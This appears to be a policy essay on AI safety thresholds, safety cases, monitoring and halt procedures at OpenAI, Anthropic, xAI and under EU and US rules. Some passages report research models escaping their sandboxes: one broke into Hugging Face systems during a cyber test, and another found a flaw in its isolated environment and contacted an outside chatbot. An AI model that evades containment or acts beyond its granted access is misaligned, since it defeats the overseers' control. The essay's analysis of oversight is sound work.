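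The laboratory-skills trial shows how this could work. Forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from using a language model. A regulator unwilling to accept a doubling could require stronger safeguards at some point below fivefold. Testers can measure the improvement in a trial, and anyone who disputes the cutoff can see which forecast it came from. The forecast may be badly wrong, but choosing a cutoff without one also involves a guess about risk, and nobody has written that guess down. That is a good reason to publish the estimates, but with ranges as wide as Righetti's, an estimate of 0.09% should not be enough to approve a model under a limit of 0.1%.

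### Risk tiers in the EU's code

The EU's Code of Practice takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", instead of numbers. The code calls for "state of the art" methods of risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define them.

Signatories must then define risk tiers by what a model can do, and they may add estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a level that the model has not reached. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed some of its abilities, or the safeguards fail. The code does not specify the size of the margin.

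OpenAI responds with three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" but defines them in words. A model reaches the second cyber tier if it gives "substantial capability uplift" to small organisations by removing obstacles to larger operations. It reaches the second weapons tier if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", a phrase also used in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has no comparable tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks companies may control better by monitoring models after release.

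The tiers contain no probabilities, although OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for all three risks. It sets in advance the levels of test performance that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

OpenAI also promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. It treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. These practices address the code's concern about missed abilities. An outsider can see whether OpenAI has placed a model in a higher tier, but not how close a lower-tier model came to the threshold or how close OpenAI would have allowed it to come.

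## Are exact thresholds better than judgement?

OpenAI's "holistic judgment" of which tier a model belongs in is what lawyers call a standard rather than a rule. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, while a law against driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, described the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule allows before anyone acts, but with a standard they leave most of that work to a court, which looks at each case afterwards.

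On this analysis, the choice depends largely on how much effort each option takes. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone has to research the right limit in advance, but it is easier to follow and enforce. Under a standard, everyone who wants to comply has to guess what a court would decide. Rules therefore save effort overall when the same situation recurs often, and standards do when cases are rare and varied.

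That seems to favour standards for frontier AI, since a company releases only a few leading models a year and each can do new things. But a court is independent of the driver, while an AI company usually judges its own model. A court also rules only after the harm is done, which is too late for a harm as large as a pandemic.

People who work on AI policy have defended three answers:

- Companies should commit to exact limits. A vague promise is hard to break, whereas a stated limit binds the company and lets outsiders see when it has exceeded or loosened that limit.
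- Companies should publish a reasoned case based on all the evidence. A fixed level implies knowledge that nobody has, so an argument that admits its uncertainty is more truthful.
- A number should start a review without deciding the outcome. Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates this way, and the American nuclear regulator uses its safety goals in roughly this way.

### What outside graders reward

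The most detailed support for exact limits comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which researchers at SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion had seven possible scores between 0 and 100%, and commitments worded "we may consider" scored lower than those worded "we will".

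Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition readers could check.

xAI's record shows why graders care about this. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Reviewers could point this out only because xAI had written the thresholds down.

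But the SaferAI researchers scored whether a commitment existed, regardless of its quality. They acknowledge that a company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch anything dangerous. xAI scored 21% on risk analysis and evaluation, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although xAI's main numerical limit was on a test of honesty with little connection to catastrophe.

The scores are themselves more exact than the judgements behind them. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. If the criteria had equal weights, raising a company's score on three of them from 25% to 50% would add 1.2 points to its total, enough to reverse that order. AI Lab Watch, another grader, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which also marks companies down for lacking measurable limits, likewise put Google DeepMind ahead, though its 33 indicators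 cover much more than the frameworks. The graders agree more on the frameworks' general weakness than on which company is ahead.

The law may discourage the precision that graders want. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. It is easier to prove that a company missed a number than that it failed to act "appropriately", so a cautious company lawyer has a reason to prefer vaguer wording.

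Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) believes companies should honour a threshold even when it seems wrong, which also supports exact limits. A commitment only makes a difference when the company would rather do something else, so if Anthropic can set a threshold aside whenever it believes crossing it is harmless, the threshold has no effect beyond Anthropic's own judgement. This is a strong argument for a threshold such as half of a named set of tasks. It is less helpful for a doubled rate of AI progress, because even a sincere company has no agreed way to measure that.

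### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to call its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The company removed that language in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the change as dialling back an agreement to pause. Anthropic kept only the narrower promise to delay development when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

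The old promise was weaker than it looked, because the policy's footnotes contained an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the exception changed. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

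The rewrite also replaced a series of fixed safety levels. The old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities, while the new one specifies them only for the next level. In place of the higher levels, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess overall risk based on what its models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the decision to go ahead depends partly on how little risk the company adds to what other companies' models already pose. A separate roadmap lists safety goals that the company grades itself on but does not promise to meet.

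Anthropic gives three main reasons. Its evaluations had not shown clearly whether models had passed the thresholds, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

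Williams and Freund report a fourth reason, that costly thresholds gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare them crossed. A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an unnecessary pause costs 1 unit and failing to pause when necessary costs 20. If the chance that the model is dangerous is p, pausing is worthwhile for society when

20p > 1 − p, so p > 1/21, or about 5%.

Now suppose the company bears the whole cost of the pause but only a twentieth of the harm. From its own point of view, pausing is worthwhile when

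p > 1 − p, so p > 50%.

A company that thinks the chance is 20% would then prefer not to pause, and if the evidence is ambiguous, it can probably find a respectable argument for not pausing. If crossing the threshold led only to a review that imposed a burden of 0.05 units and prevented half the harm, the company would want the review whenever p was above about 9%. This lighter consequence would make it easier for the company to be candid about the risk.

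Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. It applied its biological safeguards on ambiguous evidence, when they were ready and not too burdensome, but in its staff survey on automated research it followed up only the answers that suggested the threshold had been crossed. However, Anthropic has since made crossing the automated research threshold less burdensome, and it still finds that the threshold has not been crossed.

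Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed that falling behind would leave it unable to do safety research. Or it could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk. They thought it was better for Anthropic to openly drop a promise it was unlikely to keep. They also note that the rewrite did not lower any existing safeguards.

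That is a good defence of dropping the pause, but a weaker defence of the other changes. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had made the risks acceptable when it reached the next threshold for automated research. It now only recommends that the industry provide a "strong argument". A company that believes in reasoned cases could have kept that obligation. Readers of a Risk Report also depend on the company to select the evidence. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

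### OpenAI's thresholds and safety cases

OpenAI was still using its "High" and "Critical" thresholds in September 2026, although it had announced changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, which contains them. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company thought the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

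Two events prompted the change. In July, a research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical" for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools and keeping many training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules.

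On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level. The threshold is defined in words, without a number. With the right tools and access, a "Critical" model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This definition led OpenAI to act more than three weeks before it was sure the model met it. Crossing the threshold required stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release.

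Judgement had worked less well in July. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Staff may still disagree about whether a new model is as capable as Sol, but that is easier to judge than whether it is dangerous enough to monitor.

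OpenAI also wants researchers to write a safety case before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the argument for an AI model usually takes one of three forms: the model can't cause the harm, other controls would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to try.

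A safety case for the July test might have included the claims that the model was too weak to escape and that the network controls would hold. Both claims would have been false, but a reviewer could have asked what evidence supported each one and why nobody was monitoring the model in case both failed. A reviewer comparing a score with a threshold would not necessarily have asked those questions.

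In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It was still writing a framework for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. Since OpenAI's own staff decide how much evidence is enough, an outsider can criticise a bad safety case but can seldom show that the company has broken its rules.

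### Numbers that apply to actions

Some newer commitments put exact numbers on what a company does rather than on what its models can do. For example, OpenAI's November document describes a central control system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, even if the researchers who wrote the job included no way to stop it. Anyone with access could check that figure by timing a shutdown.

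A halt within 35 seconds is valuable, but that figure covers only the last part of the response to an incident. On 20 September, a model in training found a flaw in its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work two and a half hours after that. The whole response took up to 168 minutes, and most of the delay came before anyone gave the order to stop.

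OpenAI had already set a limit for that earlier stage. Staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert was of this kind, they took two hours too long. An outsider can work this out from a few published times, which is rarely possible with a capability threshold.

Anthropic announced an exact waiting period on 30 November. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly short. He assumes that six more generations of Claude might be enough for self-improvement to reach a critical level,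 in which case the waits would total 84 days.

The effect on AI progress could be smaller still, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model while they wait. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimates are based on the assumption that the wait applies throughout a period of rapid self-improvement.

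| Waiting period | Median delay before AI fully automates AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days (proposed for legislation) | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic also postponed a major training run by six weeks. By the same model's estimate, this delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A reader who judged the two measures by their length would think the six-week delay was more important.

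The terms of the wait are also partly undefined. Anthropic has to decide which models advance the frontier, when training has ended, and whether a project to make a model more reliable also makes it more capable. These questions are narrower than whether AI has doubled the pace of research, and an auditor with access to usage records could answer most of them. The wait's effect on risk is still an estimate, but the company cannot avoid the obligation to wait by disputing that estimate.

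### Judgement without published criteria

The American government's testing arrangement has neither an exact threshold nor a published standard. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

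The 30 days are easy to count, but a company cannot tell in advance what would make officials object, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike. Secrecy may be justified for some details, such as a test that reveals how to attack a power grid, but it is harder to justify for the general grounds of a decision. Companies can argue about even a vague published standard, such as "material risk", and courts can interpret it.

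In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would let the government block models posing an unacceptable risk, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Both can be right, because a fixed procedure would require officials to give reasons and let a company contest them, even though it would not make the evidence clearer.

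### What would the proposed remedies have changed?

If Anthropic's policy had included a written measurement procedure that named the breakpoint and the benchmarks in advance, its slope ratio for Mythos Preview would have been a single number instead of a range from 1.86 to 4.3. If xAI's framework had specified whether to test models with reasoning turned on, it would have produced one verdict on Grok 4 Fast. Neither procedure would have shown that the measure was a good one, or that AI had caused the speed-up Anthropic measured.

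In October 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a common measure for the whole industry, as Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, reports. He wanted rival companies to compare models by perplexity and agree on shared safety limits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the N tokens that actually occur the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

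perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. The definition is exact, but companies divide text into tokens differently, so their models' perplexities aren't directly comparable. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,250 tokens and has a perplexity of 8. If another splits it into 1,000 tokens and gives the whole passage the same probability, it has predicted the passage equally well, but its perplexity is 8^(1,250/1,000), or about 13.5.

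The companies could solve this by calculating perplexity per character and agreeing on a secret set of texts. But perplexity would still only measure how well a model predicts text, and much of the danger comes from what models do with tools and further training. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and perplexity alone could not show when a model had reached such a limit.

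A policy with an exact threshold still needs a rule for uncertain results. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. That range would cross a threshold of 2 if the policy required only part of it to reach 2, but not if the policy required all of it to. Taking the middle of the range would not have settled the matter, since the ordinary average of the two ends is exactly 2.0 and the geometric mean is about 1.8.

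Such a rule would have prevented Anthropic from choosing how to treat the uncertainty after seeing the result, but it would not have narrowed the range or settled whether AI was the cause. Almost any sufficiently vague measurement would trigger a cautious rule, so it suits consequences such as an outside review or an extra safeguard. If it required a long pause, the company would have a strong reason to argue for a narrower range.

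With access to Anthropic's survey, METR found that the lowest answer staff could choose covered every probability below 50%. Readers of the published summary could not have found this flaw. Anthropic has since given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and it can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

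Outside assessors can catch selective reporting and badly worded questions, but they cannot give an undefined quantity a definite value, and METR's range was wide despite its access. Their reviews can also come too late, as when METR sent Anthropic its review of the February risk report after the company had already assessed a much stronger model. Access during testing should reduce this delay, but neither company has given its assessors the power to stop a release.

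OpenAI started restricting Astra when it thought the model might be "Critical", so it had already taken precautions for 25 days when it confirmed the result. A formal warning level below "Critical" would make such a head start routine. Mistakes at that level also matter less, because the developer can respond by preparing safeguards or running a longer trial.

An early warning level only helps if models reach it before the main threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic's best estimate was that progress was relatively steady. The lowest value in its next estimate, in April, was 1.86 times the earlier rate. A warning level of 1.5 would have been triggered at about the same time as the threshold of 2, and people would have disputed the measurement in the same way.

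Thresholds could have expiry dates. xAI repeated its 50% limit on dishonesty in December 2025, after releasing a model that scored 71.9%. If the limit had been due to expire, xAI would have had to explain why it was keeping a limit it had not acted on. An expiry date could also force the European Commission to decide whether 10^25 operations is still the right cutoff. But if a legal threshold expired before officials agreed on a new one, the rules might no longer cover large models. The old threshold should therefore stay in force until a replacement is ready.

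A fixed date would also make it harder to time a revision to suit a particular model. Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons on 26 May 2026 and assessed Mythos 5 against the new wording in June. A scheduled revision could have made the same change. Anthropic could have shown readers the effect of the change by publishing its verdict on Mythos 5 under both wordings.
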